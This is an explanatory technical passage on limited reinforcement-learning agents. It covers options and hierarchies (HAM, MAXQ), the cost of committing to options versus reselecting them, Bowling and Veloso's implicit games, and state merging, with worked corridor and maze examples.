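A recurrent network may not need to learn what to store. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the rest. This cut the number of trained parameters by 47% to 70%, depending on the agent. The agents could still recall information after hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they did about as well as fully trained ones. In external-memory terms, the agents wrote to memory by a random rule and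 learned only how to read it. In earlier work by others, which the paper cites, agents with untrained recurrent networks failed on tasks that required counting.

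## Options and the reuse of subproblem solutions

Designers often give an agent ready-made sub-policies, such as for opening doors or leaving a room, so that it doesn't have to learn every movement from scratch. The agent then chooses among these sub-policies instead of individual actions. This can make a long task much easier to learn, but it can restrict the agent's behaviour even if the agent sees the true state.

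### What options rule out

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option ω by three components:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start
- a sub-policy π(a | s, ω), which gives the probability of each action a in state s while the option is running
- a termination function β(s, ω), which gives the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s

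A higher-level policy μ(ω | s) picks an option ω, the option runs until it stops, and then μ picks again. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step. A fixed set of options turns the task into a semi-Markov decision process, in which choices last for varying numbers of steps. Standard learning methods still work in such a process.

An agent with options can combine only the sub-policies it has. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a trained skill for opening doors, which might fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Suppose for a moment that the agent can start any option anywhere and switch options at every step. Its probability of taking action a in state s is then

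τ(a | s) = Σ_ω μ(ω | s) π(a | s, ω)

The agent's probability of taking each action is a weighted average of the options' probabilities for that action, so the agent can take an action in a state only if at least one option can take it there. The agent can choose the weights separately in each state, so the options restrict its choices in each state independently. One permitted policy is therefore at least as good as any other permitted policy from every starting state.

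Options restrict the agent further because it can't switch to another option until the current one ends. Suppose the agent in the three-state corridor sees the state and has two options, one that always goes right and one that always goes left. If it can switch at every step, it reaches the goal from state 1 in three steps. If each option lasts exactly two steps, it never reaches the goal. Going right twice takes it from state 1 to state 2 and back, and going left twice leaves it in state 1, so it is in state 1 whenever it chooses an option.

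An option that stops after each step with probability one half also lasts two steps on average, but it sometimes lets the agent choose in state 2 or 3. If the stopping probability is β, the best policy needs 4/β − 1 steps on average, which is 3 for β = 1, 7 for β = 0.5 and 39 for β = 0.1.

A designer may also make the agent use one solution wherever a given subtask comes up. This works like state aliasing even if the agent's sensors are perfect, because the agent must act the same way in different situations. Reusing one rule in states 1 and 3 doesn't hurt the corridor agent's performance, but reusing one in states 1 and 2 hurts it as much as a sensor that can't distinguish them.

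### Options, machines and subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) compares options with two other ways of building a hierarchy. One is Parr and Russell's hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM), in which the designer writes a partial program and leaves some decisions open. In an example by Klissarov and colleagues, the program makes the agent carry an object to a door after picking it up, but lets it learn which object to pick up.

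In Dietterich's MAXQ method, the designer divides the task into subtasks without writing any part of the policy. For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, how desirable each possible ending is, and which actions and smaller subtasks it may use. The agent learns a policy for every subtask.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that must pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver the passenger to another. The hierarchy has separate subtasks for getting and delivering the passenger. Both use a smaller subtask, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a marked place.

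This hierarchy restricts the taxi in two ways. Navigate may use only the four moves, so the taxi can't pick anyone up while it is navigating. Navigate also runs until the taxi arrives, so the higher-level policy can't redirect the taxi on the way.

HAM has both kinds of constraint, and the partial program adds another. Options in their simplest form constrain the agent most, because the designer supplies complete sub-policies and the agent can only choose which one to run next. Many newer methods let the agent learn its own options, so the set of policies it can represent changes during training.

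The three methods also aim at different kinds of optimality. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy consistent with the hierarchy. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns | Result of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
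| Options (simplest form) | Complete sub-policies | Which option to use when | Hierarchically optimal |
| HAM | Partial programs | The decisions left open | Hierarchically optimal |
| MAXQ | Subtasks and the value of each ending | A policy for every subtask | Recursively optimal |

Adding the ordinary actions to the agent's options removes the restriction in principle. The agent can then act one step at a time in any state, so it can follow any policy in the full policy set. For example, the corridor agent with two-step options again needs only three steps. Dietterich reports a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that their learning method converges to an optimal policy when the ordinary actions are included.

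The options then don't rule out any policies and only affect how the agent learns. Dietterich notes that it is hard to prove anything about how much they speed up learning, and that they may slow it down. Klissarov and colleagues warn that options unsuited to the environment can lead to very poor exploration.

### The two-room maze

Dietterich uses a small maze to show how a recursively optimal policy can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one. A robot starts somewhere in the left room and must reach a goal in the right room, which is connected to the left by two doors. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move earns −1. The hierarchy has two subtasks, Exit, which ends as soon as the robot has left the left room, and GotoGoal, which ends at the goal.

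The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one, so the exits have values of −2 and −6. If the designer treats both exits as equally good endings for Exit, the best policy for Exit alone is to leave by the nearer one.

If the robot starts u moves from the upper door and l moves from the lower one, it needs u + 2 moves to reach the goal through the upper door and l + 6 through the lower. The upper door is better whenever u is less than l + 4, but the robot heads for the lower door whenever l is less than u. With u = 5 and l = 3, it takes nine moves instead of seven. Its policy is recursively optimal, because it follows the shortest path in each room, but not hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy allows a better policy that always leaves by the upper door.

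MAXQ can repair this by letting the designer attach a pseudo-reward to each ending of a subtask. The agent uses these pseudo-rewards only to learn that subtask's policy. With pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower one, the robot in the example gets a total of −5 − 2 = −7 at the upper exit and −3 − 6 = −9 at the lower one, so it goes to the upper exit. The recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal, and no other policy does better in this maze.

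But the designer has to know these values before the agent has solved the task. In practice, Dietterich used a pseudo-reward of 0 for good endings and a fixed penalty such as −100 for all others. Dean and Lin (1995) proposed starting with guesses instead. Their method solves the subtasks, replaces each guess with the value of that ending under the resulting policy, and repeats. In the maze, one round of corrections is enough, because the best route from each exit to the goal doesn't depend on how the robot left the left room.

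Dean and Lin proved that their method converges, although Dietterich describes the result as hierarchically optimal in one passage and recursively optimal in another. The method solves the whole hierarchy again in each round, so it isn't always faster than solving the original task directly.

A badly chosen ending can do much more damage than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the subtask for the right room end either at the goal or when the robot leaves the room. From most cells in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room. There it starts Exit again and returns to the right room, repeating this loop forever even though each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask. Dietterich avoids this by counting only reaching the goal as a success.

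### What reuse costs

Dietterich accepts the weaker form of optimality because it makes subtasks context-free, which means a subtask's policy doesn't depend on why the agent is doing the subtask or what comes next. If the goal moves to another part of the right room, the robot can keep its nearest-door policy for Exit. This policy may not be the best for either goal, but the robot learns it only once and needs to know only its own position.

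A hierarchically optimal policy for Exit, by contrast, depends on where the goal is. If the goal can be in 20 places, a table of the best moves in the left room may need 20 times as many entries. Dietterich argues that this trade-off is general. To be hierarchically optimal, a subtask's policy must account for later rewards, so it must distinguish all the states that affect those rewards. The agent then can't in general ignore part of the state or reuse the solution elsewhere.

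How much reward is lost depends on whether the best solution varies with the context. In the taxi task, the best solution doesn't vary, because the shortest route to a marked place is the same whether or not the taxi is carrying a passenger. The task has 500 states, but Navigate needs to distinguish at most 100 combinations of square and destination. If a bumpy street bothered passengers but made no difference to an empty taxi, a single solution could no longer be best in both cases.

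Dietterich also tested MAXQ on a maze of rooms and hallways that Parr and Russell had used for HAM. MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as non-hierarchical Q-learning. But Dietterich was sure that a hand-written policy that used information about the context was better than the best recursively optimal policy, and expected HAM to do at least as well as the hand-written one. Because the subtasks had no irrelevant information to ignore, MAXQ had to store 52,043 values, while Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704.

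One compromise is to give the agent several versions of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let it choose among them. In the two-room maze, two versions of Exit are enough, one for each door. The robot can reuse both wherever the goal is, as long as it looks at the goal's position when it chooses between them.

*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) studies problems in which an agent can combine such solutions without further learning. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly and is penalized for departing from a default random walk. If V is the optimal value and λ sets the size of the penalty, then Z = exp(V/λ) satisfies a linear equation, so solutions for different endings can be added together.

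In a version of the two-room maze with this kind of penalty, let Z_U be the solution for a robot that must leave by the upper door and Z_L the solution for one that must leave by the lower door. If the exits have values of −2 and −6, the solution for a robot that may use either door is

Z = e^(−2/λ) Z_U + e^(−6/λ) Z_L

If the goal moves, only the two weights change, so the robot can reuse both solutions and still have an optimal policy for Exit. However, the designer must express the task in this special form, where the penalty makes the optimal policy partly random.

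### What commitment costs

An agent that commits to an option can lose reward if something unexpected happens before the option ends. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses. The first occurs at deployment if the agent keeps running an option after another has become better. The second comes from training, if the agent learned which options are best for an agent that commits to them but then reselects its option at every step.

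The example is a grid with a large obstacle in the middle, so the agent can reach the goal only through a corridor on the left or one on the right. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and rewards are not discounted. A higher-level policy picks a subgoal exactly five moves away, and a lower-level policy takes the shortest path to it. There are exactly two such subgoals from each cell. The table gives the average return for two higher-level policies, each the best for the way of acting it was trained for.

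| Higher-level policy trained for | Agent commits to each subgoal | Agent reselects at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Reselection | −14 | −8 |

The policy trained for commitment goes left, a route of 12 steps. When the agent reaches the bottom left corner, there is a 50% chance that the environment moves it two cells up the corridor. This takes it past its current subgoal, the cell just above the corner. A committed agent turns back to that cell and still needs 12 steps in total. An agent that reselects picks a new subgoal further on and needs only 10 steps when it is moved, so it averages 11.

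The policy trained for reselection goes right, where the corner is only one step away. In the corner, the environment has a 50% chance of moving the agent all the way up the corridor, to a cell five steps from the goal. Otherwise, the agent steps out of the corner and back in to try again, which takes two steps. On average it needs one extra try, for a total of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps.

A committed agent with the same policy heads for a subgoal halfway up the right corridor. If the environment moves it to the top, it walks back down to this subgoal. It needs 14 steps either way.

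Reselecting at deployment thus saves one step, and training for reselection saves three more. An agent that chooses single moves without subgoals can't do better than −8 either. In this grid, all the extra steps from using subgoals therefore come from commitment.

Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always come in this order, with ties possible, when one level of the hierarchy chooses options and the other chooses actions. Their proof assumes bounded rewards and some minimum chance that the task ends at each step. Reselecting can't lower the return of an agent whose higher-level policy is the best possible under commitment, because at every step the agent can keep its current option, and it switches only to an option with at least as high a value.

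In deeper hierarchies, this guarantee holds only if the top task can directly choose everything that the tasks below it can choose. Taken literally, this includes the ordinary actions.

To see why the condition matters, suppose the top-level policy can select only a subtask M, which has its own reward. M's policy has selected a smaller subtask, A, which happens to suit the top task well. If the agent starts again from the top at the next step, M's policy may select another subtask, B, which earns more of M's reward but is worse for the top task. An agent that committed to each subtask until it ended would have finished A. If the top-level policy can select A directly, the agent can avoid this loss.

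### Training agents to reselect

Policies for commitment and for reselection come from different learning targets. Let V(s, ω) be the estimated value of choosing option ω in state s. After a step to state s′ with reward r, a learner that assumes commitment moves this estimate towards

r + γ [ (1 − β) V(s′, ω) + β max_ω′ V(s′, ω′) ]

where β is the probability that the option stops in s′. A learner that assumes reselection instead uses

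r + γ max_ω′ V(s′, ω′)

as if every option stopped after one step. An agent can use this second target while it still commits to options to collect its training data.

Liu and Jing tested this approach in a grid of four rooms, where the agents learned four or eight options themselves. In the version with slips, an attempted move sometimes takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The version with jumps also has slips, but a move can instead take the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of such an event is one third.

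| Version | Options | Trained for commitment, commits | Trained for commitment, reselects | Trained for reselection, reselects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jumps | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jumps | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Liu and Jing also tried probabilities of one sixth and one half. In all twelve settings, reselecting at deployment reduced the average number of steps, and training for reselection reduced it further.

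The gains from training don't cleanly measure the loss that the theory describes, because the theory compares higher-level policies that use the same options, while in this experiment the new target also changed which options the agents learned. Liu and Jing also trained agents that committed for 500 episodes, then froze their options and learned only how to choose among them with reselection. With eight options, these agents did nearly as well as those in the last column (18.0 and 69.6 steps). With four options they did much worse (34.0 and 104.9), so better options probably explain much of the improvement in the four-option case. Results also varied widely between training runs, especially with four options.

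Liu and Jing changed only how trained agents acted, using simulated robots that learn to reach subgoals. In a navigation task with random disturbances, reselecting rather than committing raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. In the ordinary version of the task, the rate rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%, and two other tasks showed similarly small gains. This fits the idea that commitment hurts performance most when unexpected events are frequent.

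In an experiment with a simulated running robot, half-trained agents were switched to reselection and trained further. The final return was 0.5% higher with two options and 7.4% higher with eight. Both differences are small compared with the variation among the 50 runs, so they could be due to chance.

Dietterich had already found a similar benefit in a harder version of the taxi task. The agent first learned a recursively optimal policy and then used the learned values to choose the best action again at every step, which made its behaviour optimal. This required extra learning, because the agent needed accurate values in every state, not only in those where a subtask might end.

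Committing to an option is still useful during training. In the four-room grid, agents that reselected options from the beginning learned less well than those that committed. Following one option for a while takes an agent to places it would seldom reach if it reselected at every step. Frequent interruptions also give the agent little experience of what happens when an option runs to its end.

Reselecting an option also takes computation. Klissarov and colleagues point out that choosing an option may require a long search or a language model's reasoning, and that an agent that commits to its choice can do this computation once and use the result for many steps.

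### Options as memory

Committing to an option can also let an agent do things that a memoryless policy can't. While an option is running, the agent remembers which one it is and sometimes how far it has got. Dietterich notes that the list of unfinished subtasks acts as an extra part of the state, so a hierarchical policy isn't memoryless. This memory can help a great deal when different states look alike to the agent, but it gives no advantage to an agent that sees the true state, because some memoryless policy is already optimal.

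In the fully aliased corridor, the best memoryless policy takes about 11.7 steps on average. Suppose the agent instead has an option that selects right, then left, and then stops. The agent always gets the same observation, so it keeps choosing this option. Its actions are right, left, right, and it reaches the goal in three steps. Its progress through the option is the one bit of memory that solves this corridor.

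Klissarov and colleagues call an option non-Markov if it stops after a fixed number of steps, because it depends on an internal clock. Such an option doesn't fit the definition at the start of this section, in which the sub-policy and the stopping rule depend only on the state.

HAM allows this kind of memory, but MAXQ subtasks don't. One machine in Parr and Russell's maze needs six internal states to take one step back and then five steps sideways. Dietterich could only approximate this in MAXQ, with a subtask that ends when the robot is at least one square back and three squares to the side of where it began. To detect this, the subtask receives the starting position as an extra input, which works as a small memory.

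In the aliased corridor, an agent that reselects at every step would start its option afresh each time and always go right, so it would move between states 1 and 2 forever. Liu and Jing's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent's choices can depend on the true state. Occasional restarts do less harm. If the agent starts afresh halfway through the option with probability q, it needs (3 − q²)/(1 − q) steps on average, which is 5.5 for q = 0.5 and stays below 11.7 until q reaches about 0.8.

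The same option works in much longer corridors. If a corridor has 1,000 states and every second one swaps the actions, the agent reaches the goal in 1,000 steps without seeing where it is.

But the option works only if every move succeeds. If one move fails and leaves the agent where it is, the agent then goes left where it should go right, and vice versa. It walks back to state 1, where going left has no effect, and this brings the option's actions back into line with the states. A single failed move in state k therefore adds 2k steps, or nearly 2,000 close to the end of the long corridor.

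## Restricting the policies or changing the environment

So far, we have described each limitation by the policies it removes. We can also describe some limitations as changes to the environment. For example, a robot whose reverse gear has failed acts just like an unrestricted robot in a world where selecting reverse does nothing.

For most of the limitations in the earlier sections, no change to the environment has the same effect as restricting the policies. If one always did, limited agents would need no separate theory, because an unrestricted agent in the changed environment would have a deterministic policy that is best from every state, and standard methods could learn it.

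### Implicit games

Bowling and Veloso call the changed environment an implicit game. It has the same states as the original environment but may have new actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In each state, a new action â must stand for a fixed mixture of the original actions. Let κ(a | s, â) be the probability that choosing â in state s carries out the original action a. The transition probabilities of the implicit game are then

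P̂(s′ | s, â) = Σₐ κ(a | s, â) P(s′ | s, a)

This version is for a single agent. With several agents, each has its own mapping κ. The condition ensures that every policy in the implicit game corresponds to some policy, possibly stochastic, in the original environment. The condition applies only to the transitions, so the new rewards can be anything.

Suppose an agent in the three-state corridor takes a random action on 10% of its steps. In the implicit game, the new action "right" carries out the original right with probability 0.95 and the original left with probability 0.05, and the new action "left" does the reverse. The best policy in this game chooses right, left and right in the three states, and takes about 3.27 steps on average. The agent's choices are deterministic, although its behaviour in the real corridor is partly random.

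With a broken actuator, the action "reverse" in the new environment has the same effect and earns the same reward as "stand still" in the original. All other actions stay the same.

Reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to guide learning, does not change the actions or transitions. Bowling and Veloso give the example of rewarding a football robot for moving the ball forward, although the best play is sometimes a pass backward. In the corridor, a bonus of 2 for choosing right would make that action worth +1 each time. An agent that always chose right would then move between states 1 and 2 forever and collect 1 per step. The agent can still represent the policy that reaches the goal, but that policy earns only 1 in total, so the agent has no reason to choose it.

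### Which limitations fit which model

Bowling and Veloso's other model is the restricted policy set, which keeps the original environment and rewards. They classify nine limitations by which model captures them in a straightforward way:

| Limitation | Effect on the agent | Implicit game | Restricted policy set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken actuators | One action has the effect of another | Yes | Yes |
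| Hardwired behaviour | The action in some states is fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Poor control | An intended action sometimes becomes another | Yes | Yes |
| Exploration | Every action keeps a minimum probability | Yes | Yes |
| Reward shaping | The agent pursues different rewards | Yes | No |
| State aliasing | States that look alike share action probabilities | No | Yes |
| State abstraction and options | The agent acts on groups of states or through sub-policies | No | Yes |
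| Subproblem reuse | Several parts of the task share one solution | No | Yes |
| Parameterized policy | A few numbers determine behaviour in all states | No | Yes |

Bowling and Veloso observe that the last four don't lend themselves to an implicit game. They don't prove this, but the reason follows from their definition.

### The policies an implicit game allows

In an implicit game, the agent freely chooses π(â | s), the probability of each new action in each state. Its probability of carrying out the original action a is

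τ(a | s) = Σ_â π(â | s) κ(a | s, â)

In each state, the agent can thus produce any weighted average of the distributions that its new actions stand for. The set of these averages is the convex hull of the distributions. With two original actions, the hull is an interval, such as all probabilities of going right from 0.05 to 0.95. The agent chooses its weights separately in each state, so the set of all its policies is the Cartesian product of these hulls.

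Conversely, given a convex hull of finitely many distributions for each state, we can create a new action for each corner of each hull. If one state has fewer corners than another, we let some of its new actions do the same thing. So implicit games with finitely many actions give exactly the products over states of such hulls.

These products are all statewise convex, but a few statewise convex sets are not of this form. For example, a designer might require the action distribution in each state to have a minimum entropy. With three actions, the permitted distributions form a region with a curved edge, which is not the convex hull of finitely many points. We can approximate this region as closely as we like by adding more new actions, so the gap matters little in practice. Coupled restrictions are a bigger problem, because no number of new actions can reproduce them.

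The effective policy under state aliasing, Σₒ β(o | s) π(a | o), is also a weighted average, but the sensor fixes the weights β. The agent chooses only how to respond to each observation, and that response is the same in every state. In an implicit game, the agent chooses the weights and can choose them differently in every state.

The classification describes typical cases and has exceptions. If the agent can start any option in any state and choose again at every step, each fixed option is a new action, with κ(a | s, ω) equal to the option's action probabilities, so these options fit an implicit game. They no longer fit if the agent must commit to an option, because its behaviour then depends on the running option as well as the state. Strictly speaking, such an agent doesn't fit a restricted set of stationary policies either, unless we add the running option to the state.

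A policy with few parameters also fits if each parameter affects only one state. Bowling and Veloso describe robots that choose freely only at hallway intersections and follow a fixed policy in between. In the implicit game, a robot has all its actions at the intersections and a single new action everywhere else.

### Two states that look alike

Suppose states 1 and 2 of the corridor look the same to a memoryless agent. Its probabilities of going right in these states, p₁ and p₂, must be equal, so its policies lie on the diagonal of a square. In an implicit game, p₁ can take any value in one interval and p₂ any value in another, so the policies form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

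A rectangle that includes both "always left" (0, 0) and "always right" (1, 1) must be the whole square, so it also includes the policy (1, 0), which goes right in state 1 and left in state 2. If the agent also goes right in state 3, this policy reaches the goal in three steps, although the real agent needs at least 6.8 on average. The only rectangles that lie on the diagonal are single points, so an implicit game either gives the agent policies it can't follow or leaves it with just one. We could choose the best policy, with p₁ and p₂ both about 0.41, but we would have to solve the original problem first to find it.

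Changing the rewards doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the policy with p₁ = p₂ = 0.41. If we keep the original actions and discount future rewards, this policy can be optimal in a changed environment only if left and right are equally good in both states. But then every other mixture is optimal too, including always going left.

Motor noise and sensor noise differ in the same way. Suppose the agent can see all three states, but 10% of its moves go in the wrong direction. It can choose any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 independently in each state, so this is an implicit game. If instead its moves are reliable but the sensor that detects swapped actions is wrong 10% of the time, the possible pairs (p₁, p₂) form a slanted parallelogram, which no implicit game can reproduce. Both agents do best with the same probabilities (0.9, 0.1 and 0.9) and need about 3.6 steps, although only the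 first has an equivalent environment.

### Merging the states

An implicit game must keep the original states. If we dropped this requirement, we could merge states that look alike. The agent could then choose any action probabilities in the merged state, which would remove the coupling.

The merged environment needs transition probabilities. If X and X′ are groups of merged states, a natural definition is

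P(X′ | X, a) = Σ_{s in X} w(s) Σ_{s′ in X′} P(s′ | s, a)

where the weights w(s) in each group add up to one. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different weights give different environments. In their example, two merged states give rewards of 0 and 1 for the same action. Depending on the weights, the merged state can give any average reward from 0 to 1.

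The obvious choice is to weight each state by how often the agent is in it. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) gives the formula

w_π(s) = d_π(s) / Σ_{s′ in X} d_π(s′)

where d_π(s) measures how often policy π visits state s. These weights depend on the policy, so the merged environment changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour.

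In the corridor, states 1 and 2 look alike. If the agent goes right with probability p in both and always goes right in state 3, it visits state 1 on average 1/(p(1 − p)) times and state 2 on average 1/(1 − p) times. The weight of state 2 in the merged state, its share of the visits, is therefore p/(1 + p). Going left leads to state 3 only from state 2, so this is also the probability that going left from the merged state leads to state 3. Going right never leaves the merged state.

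So for fixed weights, the best policy in the merged environment always goes left there. The table lists how many steps this policy seems to need for each policy that supplied the weights.

| Agent's probability of right in states 1 and 2 | Weight of state 2 | Agent's actual steps | Predicted steps if it always goes left there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13.2 | 12 |
| 0.41 | 0.29 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
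| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 22.1 | 3.1 |

In reality, an agent that always goes left never gets out of state 1. The merged environment gives the correct average for the policy that supplied the weights, but it can be badly wrong for other policies. Recomputing the weights after the agent switches to "always left" doesn't fix this, because state 2 then has weight zero. Neither action seems to lead anywhere, so the agent can't tell which one to change.

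Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this problem. If the agent explores with a fixed random policy, Q-learning converges to the values of a merged environment whose weights come from that policy. If the agent in the corridor explores by choosing left or right with equal probability in every state, the weights of states 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.4. The learned values then favour left in the merged state and predict 3.5 steps to the goal, but an agent that acts on them stays in state 1 forever.

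Even for a fixed policy, the merged process usually isn't Markov. At the start of an episode, the corridor agent is always in state 1, so going left leaves it there. If it goes right first, it is in state 2, and going left then takes it to state 3. The average probability of 0.29 in the table is wrong in both cases.

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, two of them merged. When the agent acts at random, one action leads from the merged state back to a particular state half the time, but always if the agent has just come from there. The other action can leave the agent where it is for any number of steps, so no fixed amount of recent history is enough to predict what happens next. Accurate weights would require a belief state based on the whole history, which a memoryless agent doesn't have.

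Merging states can remove necessary information even when aliasing them does no harm. If states 1 and 3 look alike, a memoryless agent can still follow the best policy. But if we merge them, left and right in state 2 both lead to the merged state. The two actions then seem equally good whatever the weights, although one leads towards the goal and the other leads back to the start.

The choice of model also affects how much an approximate method can lose. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares methods that group states in the same way. Let ε be the largest difference between the values of an action in two states of the same group. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy to improve the reward in the true environment, converges to a policy that loses at most ε per period. Approximate value iteration and approximate policy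 iteration, which give all the states in a group the same values, can lose on the order of ε/(1 − γ) per period, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 times as much.

A designer who can choose which states to merge can avoid some of these problems. If merged states have the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, the weights make no difference. Allen and colleagues prove that a less strict condition keeps the merged process Markov if it holds for every policy that treats merged states alike. They turned this condition into a training method that doesn't need rewards. It trains a model to identify which action led from one state to the next, and to distinguish real pairs of consecutive states from shuffled ones.

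In a test on a six-by-six grid where the agent saw only noisy images, an agent using the learned representation performed as well as one that received its true position. But this method works by discarding information from observations that already identify the state, so it can't separate states that the agent's sensors don't distinguish.

### Processes built from options

Options provide a better case for changing the environment. If the sub-policies and stopping rules are fixed, what happens after the agent chooses an option depends only on the state in which it starts. The higher-level policy therefore faces a semi-Markov process with discounted transition probabilities

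P(s′ | s, ω) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(ω stops in s′ after k steps | it started in s)

The reward for choosing ω is the total discounted reward the agent expects before the option stops. The higher-level policy is unrestricted in this process.

An option can last several steps, while each new action in an implicit game lasts only one, so this isn't an implicit game. The corridor agent whose only options are to go right twice or left twice can't reach the goal from state 1. The semi-Markov process represents this correctly, whereas no mixture of single moves has the same effect as these options.

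But the process changes if the sub-policies are still learning. Suppose an option should take the corridor agent from state 1 to state 3, and its sub-policy chooses the correct action with probability q in states 1 and 2. The option then takes (1 + q)/q² steps on average, which is 6 when the sub-policy acts at random and 2 when it has learned the route.

Now suppose the agent also has a hand-written option that waits for two steps before taking the same route, so it always needs four steps. The higher-level policy should choose the hand-written option until q reaches about 0.64 and then switch to the learning option. Choosing the learning option in the same state now takes fewer steps on average than before, as if the environment had changed. If the agent has stopped using the learning option by then, it may not discover this improvement.

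A process that treats whole regions as single states may also not be Markov, because what happens after the agent enters a room may depend on the door it came through. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) addresses this with a high-level process in which the next region depends on both the current region and the previous one, which gives information about where the agent entered.

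They also start with a high-level process and train options to match it, whereas the usual approach derives the process from what the options currently do. The process is realizable if, for each combination of previous region, current region and high-level action, some option meets two conditions. From every possible entry point, the option must collect nearly as much reward as the process predicts before leaving the region, and it must reach each neighbouring region with nearly the predicted probability, after discounting for the time it takes.

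Not every division into regions allows this. In one of their grids, the agent can enter a region from the same neighbour at two points, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21. With a discount of 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching the next region are about 0.57 and 0.34. A prediction of 0.6 is close for the nearer entry but much too high for the farther one, while a prediction of 0.4 is close enough for the farther entry but underestimates what the agent can do from the nearer one.

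If the options match the process, Cipollone and colleagues prove that the loss in value compared with the high-level prediction is at most

α/(1 − γ)² + βn/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

Here α measures the error in rewards, β measures the error in transitions, n is the number of regions and γ̄ is the discount of the high-level process. The loss is small only if the match is close. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step and γ = 0.95, so the highest possible value is 20. Even with no error in transitions, a shortfall of 0.2 in the reward collected within each region can lower the value by up to 4.

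The resulting policy is near-optimal if the high-level process also never underestimates what the agent can achieve. The RARL algorithm trains the options separately and lowers any predicted rewards that turn out to be too high. The high-level process therefore changes only when the algorithm corrects it, not every time a sub-policy improves. The designer must supply the regions, and the algorithm can't change them.

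### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Some changes to the environment only move the boundary between it and the agent, as when external memory moves part of the agent into the environment. The agent's policies are still restricted, because a memoryless agent must act the same way in any two states with the same observation and memory contents.

Jiang examines what such a move changes. A program that learns to play Atari games often shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The network receives the same numbers and the learning algorithm does the same thing in both cases. But the state is the full image if the shrinking is part of the agent, and the smaller image if it is part of the environment, so the optimal value function can differ.

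Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely contexts and only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The learner can represent only one function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. We can also describe this as a single context where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data and the learner's predictions are the same in both descriptions.

The theoretical guarantees, however, are different. A standard result for this kind of learning guarantees an expected reward of at least

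v⋆ − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v⋆ is the optimal expected reward, C measures how well the data cover the actions, ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, and ε_approx is the squared error of the best function that the learner can represent. Here v⋆ is 0.5 and C is 1, and we can set ε to zero. With a single context, the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right, so the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, the prediction is always off by 0.5, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This is worthless, because the reward is never negative. With only one action, the learner can't actually lose anything.

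Jiang proves guarantees that don't depend on where we draw the boundary, using only averages over data that the agent could naturally collect. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting distribution doesn't depend on the boundary either, since we can estimate it by running the policy. However, the optimal policy and its value do depend on the boundary. At one extreme, if the state includes all future random events, the environment becomes deterministic and the optimal policy acts with knowledge of every outcome in advance.

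Such a policy can be useless for a more limited agent to imitate. In another example by Jiang, the last step of each episode is a choice between two actions, only one of which earns a reward. The expert can see which one, so it always gets the reward whatever it did earlier. The learner can't see this, so it needs to act earlier in ways that improve its odds. The expert has no reason to take those earlier actions, so copying it doesn't help.

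In the two-context example, merging the contexts is harmless because the agent's actions don't affect how often each one occurs, so the weights are always one half. In the corridor, the weights depend on the policy. Jiang notes that if we draw the environment's boundary after some of the processing, the environment may be only partially observable, but that we can restore the Markov property by treating the whole history as the state.

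Doing this for the fully aliased corridor still leaves the memoryless agent restricted. An unrestricted agent could use the history to count its steps, but the memoryless agent must act the same way after every history, so its restriction is still coupled.

### The best program for a given machine

The same choice between limiting the agent and changing its task arises when computing power is limited. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the classical idea of a perfectly rational agent, which maximizes its expected utility over all possible ways of responding to what it perceives. Real agents can't do this because working out the best action takes time. One response, which they attribute to Levesque and Brachman (1987), is to consider only environments simple enough that the best action is easy to compute.

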